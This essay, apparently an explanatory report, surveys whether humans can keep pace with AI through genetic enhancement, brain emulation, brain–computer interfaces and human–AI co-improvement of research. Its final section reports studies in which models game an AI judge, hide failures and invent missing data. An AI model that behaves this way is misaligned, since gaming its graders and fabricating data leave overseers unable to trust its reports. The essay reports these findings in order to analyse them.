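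Another version, iterated meiotic selection, needs no editing. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, shuffles a person's two sets of chromosomes and gives each new cell a single set. Researchers would make cultured cells go through meiosis, keep the cells with the best scores, combine them into new cells with two sets, and repeat. Each round would replace a human generation, with no need to wait for children to grow up. Repeated selection is far more effective than choosing once from a larger number of embryos, because each round starts with the cells selected in the one before. A third possibility is to choose the best available chromosomes from several cells and assemble them in one.

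According to *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, repeated selection could raise a polygenic score by more than 10 standard deviations. It would cost very roughly $100,000 and take a few months per genome. Benson-Tilsen multiplies 10 by a third (slightly less than the square root of 0.12) to get an IQ gain of over 3.3 standard deviations, or about 50 points.

Fifty points would be an enormous gain, but it is less than half the distance to his target of plus seven standard deviations. For an average couple to have a child at that level, the same score would have to rise by about 20 standard deviations, or by 10 if it explained about half of the variance. Parents who were already very able would start closer. However, Benson-Tilsen's figure of 12 per cent describes prediction across the population, so the problem with family circumstances applies here too. If half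 of the association isn't causal, the gain would be 25 points instead of 50.

The calculation also assumes that the effects of variants keep adding up far beyond the range scientists have observed. By chance, only about one person in 10²³ would have a polygenic score 10 standard deviations above the mean. A commenter on one of Benson-Tilsen's articles objects that small effects measured in ordinary people may interact or cause harm when someone combines hundreds of them, and that it would take decades to find out. Breeders have greatly changed traits in animals and plants by repeated selection, which suggests that effects can keep adding up over a large range. But chickens bred for fast growth often have leg and heart problems, and Benson-Tilsen himself expects health problems if anyone pushes a trait too far.

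The cellular methods aren't ready either. Nobody has a reliable way to put cultured human cells through the repeated cycles of meiosis that the method needs. Benson-Tilsen thinks the main bottleneck is the epigenomic state, the chemical marks and packaging that determine which genes in a cell are active. Eggs and sperm have particular patterns of marks, and an embryo with the wrong pattern may not develop properly even if its DNA is perfect.

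Researchers have made some progress on keeping these marks intact. An advocates' page, *Human embryo genetic engineering technology platform*, describes a 2020 result in which one added chemical preserved important marks inherited from the parents and kept human embryonic stem cells stable for several months, in principle long enough for extensive editing. Jerabek and colleagues also grew three stem cell lines from their edited embryos. But growing stem cells from an embryo is much easier than turning a heavily modified stem cell into a healthy child, which nobody has done.

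Benson-Tilsen's technical survey, *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, covers methods he considers plausibly feasible within two decades. If one took the full twenty years to develop, the first scientists born using it would start work 40 to 45 years from now.

### Adult brains and brain emulation

Gene editing in adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Doctors would deliver an editor to a person's brain cells and introduce variants associated with higher IQ. Benson-Tilsen gives an optimistic ceiling of two to three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. That would be a large gain for an already outstanding scientist, and she could benefit from it during her career.

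He expects less from adult editing than from germline methods because many of the relevant genes act in childhood. By adulthood, some of them have switched off, the periods when the brain learns most easily have passed, and the brain has accumulated damage. The edits would also never reach many cells. He estimated his ceiling informally from these considerations, and no experiment supports a particular figure.

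Gene editing does work in some patients. In 2023 the Food and Drug Administration approved a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell anaemia, and in 2025 doctors treated a baby with a potentially lethal genetic disorder using base editors made for that child. But doctors can edit blood cells in a laboratory and return them to the patient, and the baby's treatment targeted the liver, which is relatively easy to reach through the bloodstream. The brain has a barrier that keeps most large molecules out, and a treatment to raise intelligence would have to make many changes in billions of brain cells. Nobody has shown that such editing makes a healthy adult more intelligent.

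Researchers would also have little data. Benson-Tilsen points out in *FAQ*, an article on whether genetic methods would arrive too late, that someone who tries a treatment on one volunteer and waits a year has a single data point. Volunteers also get better at IQ tests with practice, which makes the result hard to interpret. He expects adult methods to take decades without a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. If such a project existed, he says, he would probably leave genetics to join it.

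His other biological ideas for adults are at an even earlier stage. One is to find signalling molecules that restore some of a child's ability to learn. Another is to transplant more than 100 million neurons into the brain, although nobody can yet grow suitable neurons or predict whether they would connect usefully.

Whole-brain emulation would involve scanning a biological brain in enough detail to simulate it on a computer, then speeding up or improving the simulation. Scientists understand a good deal about what happens in a neuron within a second, but much less about slower processes, which Benson-Tilsen considers essential for thought. A full test would also be extremely expensive.

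He regards emulation as dangerous mainly because partial success might produce a major advance in AI. A simulation that reproduced how the brain learns, but not the person whose brain it was, would be a new kind of AI system. It could be made larger than a human brain, and its values might have drifted from human ones. Emulation could therefore speed up AI development even if researchers had meant it to help people keep up.

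### Ethical and political objections

Benson-Tilsen answers the objection that an embryo can't consent by saying that parents could also choose variants for health and sanity. Few of the many irreversible decisions parents make for their children involve a technique whose failures might take decades to appear. Ana Iltis, a bioethicist, told Zimmer that some harms might not be evident until after birth.

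The medical case for taking that risk is narrower than the companies' publicity suggests. Fyodor Urnov, a geneticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that most couples who carry a disease can use ordinary IVF and choose an unaffected embryo. That doesn't work for every couple. NPR interviewed one that went through repeated rounds of IVF to avoid passing on a hereditary cancer syndrome, obtained one healthy embryo and lost the pregnancy. They have since invested in Origin and given it three affected embryos for research. Urnov suspects that the companies' real business is baby improvement. Tie denies that this is true of Origin. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute, thinks editing might one day prevent some diseases, but he considers trying to enhance intelligence very unsound and worries that a rushed mistake would set back the whole field.

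Critics also see a return to eugenics. In the twentieth century, governments that claimed to know which traits were good sterilised people against their will. Benson-Tilsen distinguishes that from what he calls genomic emancipation, in which parents make their own choices and nobody in power ranks the results. He proposes rules against pressuring parents, as well as research to make polygenic scores work equally well for people of every ancestry, which they currently don't.

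This is a better answer to the charge of state coercion than to worries about social pressure. If enhanced children did better at school and work, parents who had never wanted the technology might feel obliged to use it, and those who couldn't afford it would see their children fall behind. Critics are also suspicious of the movement's associations. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* covers a June 2025 Berkeley Genomics Project conference whose guests, according to several participants, included a blogger known for promoting race science. Benson-Tilsen would neither confirm nor deny that the blogger was there.

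Political support for embryo enhancement could grow or shrink. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses* describes scientists' concern that the United States is becoming more accepting of it. R. Alta Charo, a bioethicist, fears that clinics in countries with looser rules will attract "genome-editing tourism". That could produce the first enhanced children sooner, but the clinics would probably keep poor records of what they did and how the children fared, so researchers would learn less.

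Another objection is that smarter people might build dangerous AI faster. Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, accepts that some of them would work on AI but expects the overall effect to be good. He argues that if making everyone less intelligent wouldn't reduce the danger, it would be a strange coincidence for today's level to be exactly the safest one. He also thinks that making AI safe takes more understanding than making it powerful, and that smarter researchers would see the danger more clearly. But many smart people already disagree about the danger, and a laboratory could hire a few enhanced researchers long before society became wiser.

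### Whether the children would grow up in time

Benson-Tilsen estimates that an enhanced child would take at least 15 to 20 years to become a scientist. He concedes in *FAQ* that genetic methods would be "almost totally useless" if AI with general, self-improving intelligence arrived within 15 years, but he gives several reasons to pursue them anyway.

His main reply is that such AI may take much longer. He attributes most of AI's recent progress to training on things that people have written and done. In his view, this lets models reproduce human skills without much of the ability that created them. He points to the large amounts of data that models need to learn, and to their weakness at inventing good new concepts. He also doubts that AI's help with coding will speed up the most important research, because coding isn't what limits that research.

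The explanation is plausible for models that only imitate text, but less convincing for reinforcement learning. A commenter on the article argues that a model can develop skills that the people who set its task never had, given only a short description of the task and a way to grade the answers. The commenter still expects AI systems to learn new, deep skills slowly, because each major round of learning would require building another model. So Benson-Tilsen may be right that progress will take longer than AI companies expect, even if imitation explains less of it than he thinks.

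He also shows that betting on slow methods can make sense even if AI will probably arrive first. Suppose that each year, if such AI hasn't yet arrived, there is a 5 per cent chance that it will. The median arrival is then less than 14 years away, but there is still a 13 per cent chance that it won't have arrived after 40 years, and an 8 per cent chance after 50. If enhanced people could remove the danger, doing so in year 40 instead of year 50 would prevent catastrophe in about 5 per cent of cases. With a yearly chance of 10 per cent, the benefit falls to about 1 per cent.

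For someone who believes that human survival is at stake, 1 per cent is a lot. But the same arithmetic suggests that the AI will probably arrive before augmentation can help. If the genetic methods took 10 years to develop and the children another 25 to become researchers, the chance that they would start work before the AI arrived would be about 17 per cent on the first assumption and under 3 per cent on the second. A constant yearly chance is only a convenient assumption, but Benson-Tilsen's argument doesn't need augmentation to be likely to come first, so he can consistently work on it while expecting AI to outpace it.

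A halt on AI, which several of the people who favour augmentation also want, would improve those odds. Benson-Tilsen questions the point of a halt if nobody uses the time to find a lasting solution, and he thinks making people more capable would be a good use of it. But the halt would have to last for decades while the children grew up. In that time, computers would probably become cheaper and more people would learn how to build the forbidden systems, so the halt would become harder to enforce. Benson-Tilsen himself doubts that a ban could stop basic research.

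He also hopes that a credible plan for raising human intelligence would weaken the motive for building dangerous AI, since people could expect cures and prosperity from human scientists instead. He presumes this effect would be fairly small.

AI might also shorten the wait by speeding up biological research. Origin is already using cells that carry disease mutations to test gene editors designed with AI's help. Better models might improve polygenic scores, predict which edits would damage DNA, or identify how to give a cultured cell the right epigenomic state. Stem cell experiments give results in days or weeks, so an AI system that chose experiments well could save years.

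However, intelligence can't make a pregnancy or a childhood much shorter. It also can't show in a month what a genetic change does to a person over thirty years, unless someone first builds a simulation of human development accurate enough for regulators to trust. Suppose that, without AI's help, a germline method needs 15 years of laboratory research, then a 10-year study of the first children, then 22 years for a larger group to grow up, for a total of 47 years. If AI made the laboratory research ten times as fast, the total would still be 33.5 years. Skipping the study would cut the total to 23.5 years, but many children would then be created by a method whose effects nobody had observed.

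Relying on AI to develop human enhancement has a further difficulty. An AI system that could do 15 years of biology in 18 months might do much the same in other sciences, and AI would then already have outpaced the people it was helping to enhance. A specialised system might be an exception, since a program that designs excellent gene editors needn't be any good at physics or AI research.

AI could help more with adult methods, because researchers wouldn't have to wait for a child to grow up. An AI system that suggested better treatments, or found a way to measure intelligence that practice doesn't distort, would reduce the number of experiments needed. Each experiment would still take time. Benson-Tilsen thinks a person whose brain had changed might need months or years to develop the new ways of thinking the change made possible, and researchers couldn't be sure until then that the treatment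 had worked.

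## Whether brain–computer interfaces could let people keep up

A brain–computer interface avoids the longest delay in the genetic methods, because surgeons can implant one in an adult. It also doesn't require improving the brain itself. Its advocates believe people with a fast enough connection to AI could share in its gains.

### The argument for a faster connection

Elon Musk founded Neuralink, the best-known implant company, in 2016. He makes his case at length in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, from August 2024. He regards phones and computers as a layer that people have already added to their brains but exchange information with very slowly. A speaker has to compress an idea into a few words and the listener has to unpack them, which loses much of the idea. Musk estimates that a person communicates less than one bit per second, averaged over a day. (A bit is the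 information in a choice between two equally likely options.) He says that dealing with a person would be "like talking to a tree" for an AI system that could communicate at terabits per second. He wants a connection fast enough for symbiosis with AI, which he described to Axios as a sort of "democratization of intelligence".

The one-bit average is a poor guide to the problem because what matters is how fast people communicate when they are trying to. Musk gets the average by observing that a day has 86,400 seconds and that people produce fewer than 86,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a day. That counts each token as one bit, though most carry more. The average is also low because people spend most of the day asleep, silent or listening, which a faster implant wouldn't change.

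Sam Altman co-founded a rival company, Merge Labs, which raised $252 million from OpenAI and other investors. In Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, his co-founder Alex Blania calls very capable AI and a device that helps people use it "equally important". OpenAI argues in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that computers become more useful each time people gain a more direct way to express what they want. Some investors expect that people may feel compelled to augment their brains to take advantage of AI, according to Bloomberg's *Altman's Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026). The futurist Ray Kurzweil has joined Subsense, a start-up still testing its technology on mice, according to Fortune (2026).

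### Reading from the brain and writing to it

Neuralink's first product, Telepathy, lets paralysed people control a computer. In *The Merge*, Vance describes the January 2024 operation on the first participant, Noland Arbaugh. A surgeon removed a circular piece of his skull, and a robot sewed very fine threads into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Electrodes on the threads pick up electrical signals from nearby neurons. A device the size of a coin sends the data to a computer wirelessly.

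Software called a decoder then interprets the signals. To train it, the participant tries to move a hand towards a target on the screen. The hand stays still, but neurons in the motor cortex fire, and the decoder learns which firing patterns go with which attempted movements. It can then turn new patterns into cursor movements. According to Neuralink's account in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, after a few minutes participants stop thinking about the hand and just send the cursor where they want it. A speech implant works in much the same way, except that the participant tries to speak and the decoder produces words.

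Engineers can train the decoder without a theory of thought if they have many examples in which they know what the participant was attempting. They can get these by asking the participant to move left or say "hello". Such examples are much harder to collect for a half-formed idea about physics, because neither the engineers nor the participant can say exactly what the idea was.

Writing to the brain is harder still. An electrode can make neurons fire by passing a current, but producing a particular experience requires knowing which neurons to stimulate and in what pattern. Vision is a relatively easy case because the visual cortex is laid out roughly like a map of what the eyes see, so a pulse at one point can produce a spot of light at a fairly predictable place. Scientists have no comparable map for knowledge of chemistry. Neuralink plans to use the visual map in Blindsight, a product for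 blind people, which Musk expects to provide low-resolution vision at first and better-than-human vision eventually.

Electrodes also damage the tissue they enter, and scarring weakens their signals over time. Merge Labs hopes to avoid this by using ultrasound, which can reach many centimetres into the brain. The most aggressive current implants reach a few millimetres. The company's founders say ultrasound can resolve details of about 100 microns, but a cube of cortex that wide contains dozens of neurons, so they want to add proteins that would make neural activity easier to detect. Gene therapy would probably be needed to deliver the proteins, and Core Memory notes that no current gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain. Blania expects the work to take many years.

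### How fast people can communicate through an implant

In the standard test of cursor control, a participant clicks on highlighted squares in a grid. If the grid has about 1,000 squares, each correct click conveys about 10 bits, because ten yes-or-no choices can pick out one item from 1,024. One correct click per second therefore scores about 10 bits per second, and mistakes lower the score.

In 2017, three volunteers in a Stanford University study scored 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* reports that Arbaugh reached 9.51 in 2024, 133 days after his surgery. By January 2026, a participant named Nick had exceeded 10 in his first week. Neuralink says able-bodied people average 8 to 10 with a mouse, so its best participants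 can now control a cursor about as well as the average able-bodied person.

Two participants in BrainGate, an academic research programme, typed at up to 22 words per minute by attempting finger movements, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. Live in the Future, a blog, reports that they made no word errors in 81 per cent of test blocks. Neuralink reports up to 40 words per minute from participants who linked letters to ten imagined fingers. That top speed is close to an ordinary keyboard user's, though a fast typist can exceed 100 words per minute.

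Among brain–computer interfaces, speech implants produce text fastest. In 2023, Francis Willett and colleagues decoded attempted speech at 62 words per minute, but got nearly a quarter of the words wrong when the vocabulary was large. Neuralink has since reported 75 words per minute with an error rate of 5.8 per cent, from one participant in the first week of use. This early result may not apply to other users, according to the Russian-language report *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026). Ordinary conversation runs at about 150 words per minute, roughly twice the speed of the best speech implant. The report also describes a prototype that lets a man who can no longer move or speak silently tell Grok, an AI agent, to operate his computer.

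Neuralink's figures are self-reported, and companies tend to publish their best participants' results. Paradromics, which makes a competing implant, reports a much higher rate of over 200 bits per second. But this measures how much information the device can extract in a benchmark test, not how fast a patient can communicate. Paradromics cautions that the result can't be expected to carry over directly to other uses.

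Musk predicted in 2024 that scores would rise to 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a million within five years. A million is about 100,000 times the best cursor score that Neuralink had published by January 2026. He expected much of the gain to come from extra electrodes, but the cursor results don't support that so far. Arbaugh reached 9.51 bits per second with only about 15 per cent of his electrodes active, after most of his threads had pulled out of position. Neuralink changed its methods and says the signal was better in 18 of the next 20 participants, yet its best published score is only slightly above Arbaugh's. Nick needed a week where Arbaugh needed months, so better signals may make an implant quicker to learn without making it much faster to use. But this comparison involves very few people, who may differ in skill.

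### Whether thought is the limit

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that people process task-relevant information at about 10 bits per second, whether they are typing, moving, perceiving or remembering. Jiang (2026) uses this estimate in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* to argue that faster implants will bring diminishing returns.

The estimate counts only differences that change the outcome. Pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder doesn't. A very fast typist who writes 120 words a minute, at five characters a word, produces 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character conveys only about one bit, which gives about 10 bits per second. By the same calculation, Neuralink's speech result comes to about 6 bits per second and ordinary conversation to about 12.

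Jiang gives the example of someone solving a Rubik's cube. Dozens of muscles constantly make fine adjustments, but the solver chooses the next turn only a few times a second. A machine that read those choices directly from the brain and turned the cube would save some time on each turn, but the solver would still have to decide what to do next.

If the speed of thought is the limit, implants most help people whom injury or illness keeps well below 10 bits per second. A healthy person who can type and talk is already close to the limit. Zheng and Meister half-jokingly suggest that typing through an extremely advanced Neuralink device might be about as fast as making a phone call.

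The estimates are good evidence of what people do now, but they don't prove that nobody could go faster. As Jiang acknowledges, they come from people using their natural bodies, and the brain might carry a faster stream of plans or meanings that never reaches the muscles. The low figures for perception and memory make this less likely, because those tasks depend less on movement. Jiang also points out that brain rhythms have kept similar frequencies across mammals even though brain volume grew several thousandfold, perhaps because brains evolved to control muscles, which work at similar speeds in different mammals. This argument is suggestive, but it doesn't test whether people could go faster.

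Even ten bits per second is enough to choose between a thousand options every second, and one short sentence can set an AI agent to work for hours. People can therefore direct a powerful system despite their slow output, but a healthy person can give the same instruction with a keyboard.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that screens are already a good way to get information into the brain. People read quickly, and the visual system delivers the words in a form the brain can use. An implant would have to connect new knowledge to what the person already believes and knows how to do, in the brain's own format, which no one has deciphered yet. Musk says he usually listens to podcasts at one and a half times normal speed, and sometimes at double. People can evidently take in speech faster than others produce it, even without an implant, but double speed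 is far short of a thousandfold gain.

Jiang argues that copying a pattern of activity from a pianist's brain wouldn't make someone else a pianist, because the pattern would have to fit the other person's hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes. Brain stimulation might still speed up practice. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write purely factual knowledge into the brain, which matters more for research than physical skills do.

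People also need time to judge AI output. The Conversation describes a hypothetical airport security worker with an implant that scans faces and raises alerts. Criminals might fool the software with small changes to their appearance, and receiving alerts directly in the brain would not protect the worker from that error. Similarly, a scientist who received an AI system's proof in a millisecond would still have to check it or trust it.

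### What the advocates can reply

Musk's best reply is that people think slowly partly because they have to turn ideas into words. He believes that much of the brain's work is compressing ideas in this way, and that a direct connection might make it unnecessary. But he admits that compression may be useful, since it forces people to work out what matters most. He says that anyone receiving the faster signals would need an implant too. Nobody has yet shown that a person can send a complex idea without first putting it into some definite form.

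AI could also do more of the decoding. OpenAI expects AI to interpret what people want from limited and noisy brain signals. Altman has imagined thinking a question and getting ChatGPT's answer, an idea that R&D World describes as a read-only link. Good prediction would let people produce more words per minute, as predictive text does on a phone. But if a decoder wrote a whole page from a brief signal, the AI would supply most of the content. The person would also have to confirm that the page was what they meant, because a decoder may pick up words that someone is reading silently or has decided not to say.

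Merge Labs can reasonably object that today's results come from small patches of the brain that control movement or speech. An interface to the whole brain might do something that cursor tests wouldn't detect. That possibility is a good reason to do the research, but it isn't evidence that such an interface would help people reason.

Even successful brain–computer interfaces might not let people keep up with AI. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a person who can download experiences from the internet and control ten computers by thought. An AI system might do the same ten thousand times faster while controlling a million computers, so they see little hope of people staying competitive this way.

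### Connecting brain tissue to brain tissue

Benson-Tilsen doubts that connecting a brain to a computer would greatly improve the brain's ability to solve hard problems. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he argues that programmers don't know how to process signals in ways useful to a mind. But neurons already organise themselves when they connect to other neurons, so he suggests using electronics only as wiring between pieces of brain tissue.

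One kind of interface would add connections between distant areas of the same brain. About half of the human brain is white matter, the long fibres that carry signals between regions, compared with about a tenth of a rodent's brain. Benson-Tilsen infers that fast long-range communication matters for intelligence. He guesses that artificial links would be faster than nerve fibres, take up less space and use about as much energy.

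He estimates that a major effect on problem-solving would probably require more than a million connections, and that current implants provide fewer than ten thousand. McGill reports in *2026 Annual Report*, a personal newsletter, that Neuralink's current implant has 1,024 electrodes and that the company plans more than 25,000 channels by 2028. The current number would have to double about ten times to reach a million. Even if Neuralink met its 2028 target, it would still need a fortyfold increase. Some electrodes also fail, and a link between two brain areas has to write signals as well as read them.

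Adding more of today's electrodes may not work. Benson-Tilsen says they kill more neurons than they record, so a million could do serious harm. Electrodes also wouldn't reproduce the two-way signaling of natural connections, which may be important for learning.

Linking two people's brains might need about a hundred times fewer connections, so devices not much larger than today's could be enough. Benson-Tilsen thinks this is worth trying, but he isn't sure that two connected people would be much better at hard problems than two people talking. He also suggests connecting a brain to neurons growing in a vat, which could in principle expand without limit if anyone learned to grow useful tissue.

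Neuralink has patented a related idea, described in Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026). Technicians would grow neurons outside the body and lay them on the surface of the cortex, where they would grow into the brain. A camera or electrodes would read the neurons' activity, and light would stimulate them. This might avoid pushing wires into the brain, but a patent doesn't show that the method works in people.

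Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, uses a mathematical model, without experiments, to compare brain–machine interfaces with brain organoids, which are small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. In the model, a natural brain has a fixed capacity, and a machine or an organoid adds to it. Kitamura assumes that people can give real consent only to decisions their own brains have processed. A machine in the model can grow without limit, but it can't exchange more information with the brain than the brain can handle, so the person eventually becomes the bottleneck. An organoid would raise that limit by enlarging the brain itself, but Kitamura assumes that a larger organoid poses a greater risk to the person's identity.

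Kitamura recommends combining the two, because the machine would supply some of the capacity and the organoid could be smaller. But the combination avoids the limit on consent only if the organoid keeps growing, which also keeps increasing the risk to identity. The model also depends on the assumption that extra tissue would add useful intelligence, which nobody has shown.

Its treatment of AI is still instructive. Kitamura assumes that AI's ability grows exponentially, so that it doubles at regular intervals. If augmentation multiplies a person's ability by a factor M and then stops, it delays the moment when AI overtakes them by

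delay = log₂(M) × AI's doubling time

If AI's ability doubled every year, an implant that made people twice as able would keep them ahead for one more year, and one that made them ten times as able would do so for a little over three. To stay ahead for good, people would need augmentation that kept improving as fast as AI. Kitamura leaves the speed of augmentation research for future work.

### Restoring function and improving reasoning

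The evidence that implants can restore lost abilities is strong. Among people with Neuralink's device, Arbaugh has gone back to studying neuroscience, and Nick has fed himself with a robotic arm. Neuralink had implanted the device in 21 people by January 2026 and more than 30 by November, when the US Food and Drug Administration allowed it to start a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support an application for approval. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant remains experimental and that the company hasn't said how many people the trial will include. Neuralink claims that the device has caused no serious adverse effects.

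These are large gains for the people concerned, but they don't show that an implant makes anyone better at reasoning. Arbaugh's implant lets him play chess on his laptop by thought, but it doesn't help him choose better moves. The trials involve people who have lost movement or speech, and they mostly measure how quickly participants control a computer, so they can't show what an implant would do for a healthy scientist.

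Merge Labs co-founder Sumner Norman thinks restoration and augmentation "live on a continuum", and that the same technology will eventually provide new functions. That is plausible for vision or for controlling extra machines, where engineers could extend an ability that already works. It is less convincing for reasoning, because existing implants don't restore reasoning.

Companies have also proposed devices that wouldn't require surgery. Contrary Research reports that Nudge, which uses focused ultrasound to stimulate deep parts of the brain, hopes eventually to sell a headphone-like device that would improve healthy people's mood and cognition. Benson-Tilsen guesses that magnetic stimulation through the skull might remove something holding a person back, but probably wouldn't improve the best thinking they are capable of.

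Healthy people may have to wait some time to learn whether brain–computer interfaces could help them keep up with AI. Musk says Neuralink should consider augmenting them only once thousands of patients have used its implants for years with minimal risk. He hopes to let paralysed users communicate faster than able-bodied people, so they may be the first to show whether a faster connection also helps a person think.

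## The case that AI research still needs people

AI could outpace every form of human augmentation and still depend on people to do AI research. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, a paper from FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, Weston and Foerster (2025) argue that developers should have AI do this research with people, an approach they call co-improvement. They accept that AI will eventually surpass people "in all task metrics, and by a large margin". But they think that trying to remove people from research as soon as possible is a slower and more dangerous route to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

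### What the co-improvement paper argues

Weston and Foerster point out that people and AI systems are currently good at different things, so a team of both should get further than either alone. They don't measure the difference, and they expect AI to overtake people in more and more areas.

They also expect mixed teams to find new paradigms sooner. A paradigm here is a way of building AI that most later work adopts. One of their examples is AlexNet, a neural network that learned to recognise objects from ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. Another is training the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, on text from the web. Each needed new training data and a new method, and researchers tried many approaches that failed before they found the combination that worked. A strong AI collaborator should shorten the search for the next paradigm.

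Weston and Foerster argue that AI research is safer when people take part in every step, because they have more chances to change course. An autonomous system told to "solve AI" might pursue a version of that goal that ignores what people need. Weston and Foerster also hope that AI with superhuman ability in machine learning theory could help people design provably safe systems.

They want people and AI to share almost every research activity: choosing problems, creating benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems), inventing methods, planning and running experiments, and analysing errors. They also include safety methods, computing infrastructure, practical applications, writing up results, and debates among several people and an AI system. To make this possible, developers would test models on these collaborative skills and train them to improve, as they already do for coding.

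This position paper reports no experiment, so its claims that co-improvement would be faster and safer rest on argument. The history shows that past breakthroughs took people a great deal of work, but no AI system could have made them at the time, so the history can't show whether a mixed team would beat an autonomous system now. The claim that training would improve collaborative skills has better support, since training worked for coding.

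### The first experiments

Weston's group has since tested part of the proposal. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks using tools, to create benchmarks for other research agents. The agent wrote ten tasks, saw how well several models did on them, and revised the tasks over ten rounds. An AI judge rejected versions with defects such as leaked answers. Low scores were a good result, because a benchmark that every model passes is of little use.

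Working alone, the agent produced a benchmark on which its own underlying model scored 90 out of 100. When a researcher told it in one sentence to test whether an author's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism, the model scored 84.4 on the resulting benchmark. When a researcher wrote detailed instructions and chose the source material, the score fell to 43.5. Claude Opus 5, which had no part in building the three benchmarks, scored 98, 83.1 and 65.9 on them. On another topic, though, detailed direction lowered Claude's score only from 90.7 to 84.4.

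The cleanest comparison came from a run that had stalled after five rounds. The team continued it twice, once with three instructions about how to build the tasks and once without. The final score was 64.2 with the instructions and 88.1 without them. Everything else was the same, so the instructions probably caused much of the difference, although chance could also affect a single pair of runs with ten tasks each.

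These results are decent evidence that specific direction helps today's agents and that a vague goal helps little. They are weaker evidence that the direction has to come from a person, because the team didn't test detailed instructions from a more capable AI system. The autonomous agent also chose its own subject, so its benchmark differed from the others in more than the amount of human help. Li and colleagues expect the pattern to change as models improve.

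They also trained models to work with simulated users who clarified their requests or changed their minds. One model's success rate on coding problems that unfolded over several exchanges rose from 37.2 to 50.6 per cent. The result supports the claim that developers can train models to collaborate, but it doesn't show that people working with such models do better AI research.

### Whether people would stay necessary

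Weston and Foerster expect successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligent system "with ability to self-improve". They also envision a world in which people are "always a necessary" part of science, the economy and every kind of decision. These statements seem to conflict, since a system that can improve itself doesn't need people to improve it.

The two statements are compatible if people are necessary because a rule requires them, just as a bank can require two signatures on a large payment that one employee could make alone. Weston and Foerster's wording supports this reading, since they "envision" such a world and urge AI researchers to bring it about. Someone could agree with this recommendation and still believe that AI will one day be able to do all the research itself.

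But the paper's argument that keeping people involved speeds up research works only while people still contribute something that AI can't. After that, their involvement would slow the research down, and the case for keeping them would rest on safety and on the value of people governing themselves. A company that removed its researchers could then move faster than one that kept them. Competitors would have to agree to keep people involved, or governments would have to require it, and the paper doesn't explain how either would happen.

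Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed the paper in issue 437 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. He called co-improvement "a sensible goal which may be hard to achieve". It reminded him of a scene in the television series *The Wire* in which a rising criminal tells a security guard, "You want it to be one way, but it's the other way". Clark wrote that the researchers were perhaps "just grasping for a world that is unlikely to exist".

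Clark doesn't dispute that co-improvement would be safer, but he doubts whether it will happen because he thinks automated AI research is probably close. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he later gave a more than 60 per cent chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. He makes that forecast as someone who can see the work inside a leading company, but his review gives no technical reason why people would stop being useful.

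### The evaluator problem

One technical reason to expect people to remain useful is that an AI system can't improve itself without a way to tell whether a change made it better. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 for *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and found this difficulty in every branch of the subject. An evaluator, in their terms, is anything that judges the result, such as a software test, another AI model or a person. Self-improvement works when an evaluator can reliably check the answers and degrades otherwise.

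The most reliable evaluators are formal ones, such as a program that checks mathematical proofs. It accepts only valid proofs, so developers can train a model against it for as long as they like without rewarding a false success. Testing code is a little less reliable, because wrong code can pass if the tests don't cover the mistake. An AI judge can be wrong about anything beyond its abilities, and a model trained against it may learn to produce answers that the judge rates highly instead of doing the task well. A model's confidence in its own answer is the easiest signal to obtain and the easiest to inflate.

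Google's AlphaEvolve can improve programs because it has a good evaluator. It writes many versions of a program, measures them automatically and builds on the best. Google has used the results to speed up calculations in its own AI infrastructure. In the Mirror Loop experiment, by contrast, models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds with no outside check. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55 per cent, and the models mostly reworded their earlier answers. When they were given a single outside check in the third round, the amount of new information rose again.

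A model that checks its own work tends to miss its mistakes. Training that rewards confident answers can even make the model more likely to repeat its most confident errors. The same can happen when a different model trained on similar data does the checking.

AI research tasks range from easy to hard to check. It is easy to check whether a change makes training code run faster while giving the same output. It is harder to tell whether a surprising result is real, and nobody can quickly check whether a line of research will matter in three years. Models can also hide their failures. One test in the survey put seven leading models in situations where the honest response was to admit failure, and they failed to act with integrity in 34.2 per cent of cases. When the data they needed was missing, all seven models invented it, though some disclosed this.

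Better evaluators might not be enough to replace people. Chen and colleagues call people the field's "verification layer of last resort". They distinguish judging a research direction from thinking of one, and from noticing that a question is no longer worth answering. A system with an honest, accurate evaluator could still spend years getting better at the wrong thing.

Their ranking of evaluators is a pattern they saw in the literature, not a measured law. Most of the papers were only months old, and AI companies publish little about their most advanced work. People, too, are imperfect evaluators, and the problem shows only that self-improvement needs information from outside the model, which needn't come from a person. An experiment can provide it, and AI experiments produce a numerical result more often than experiments in most sciences do.

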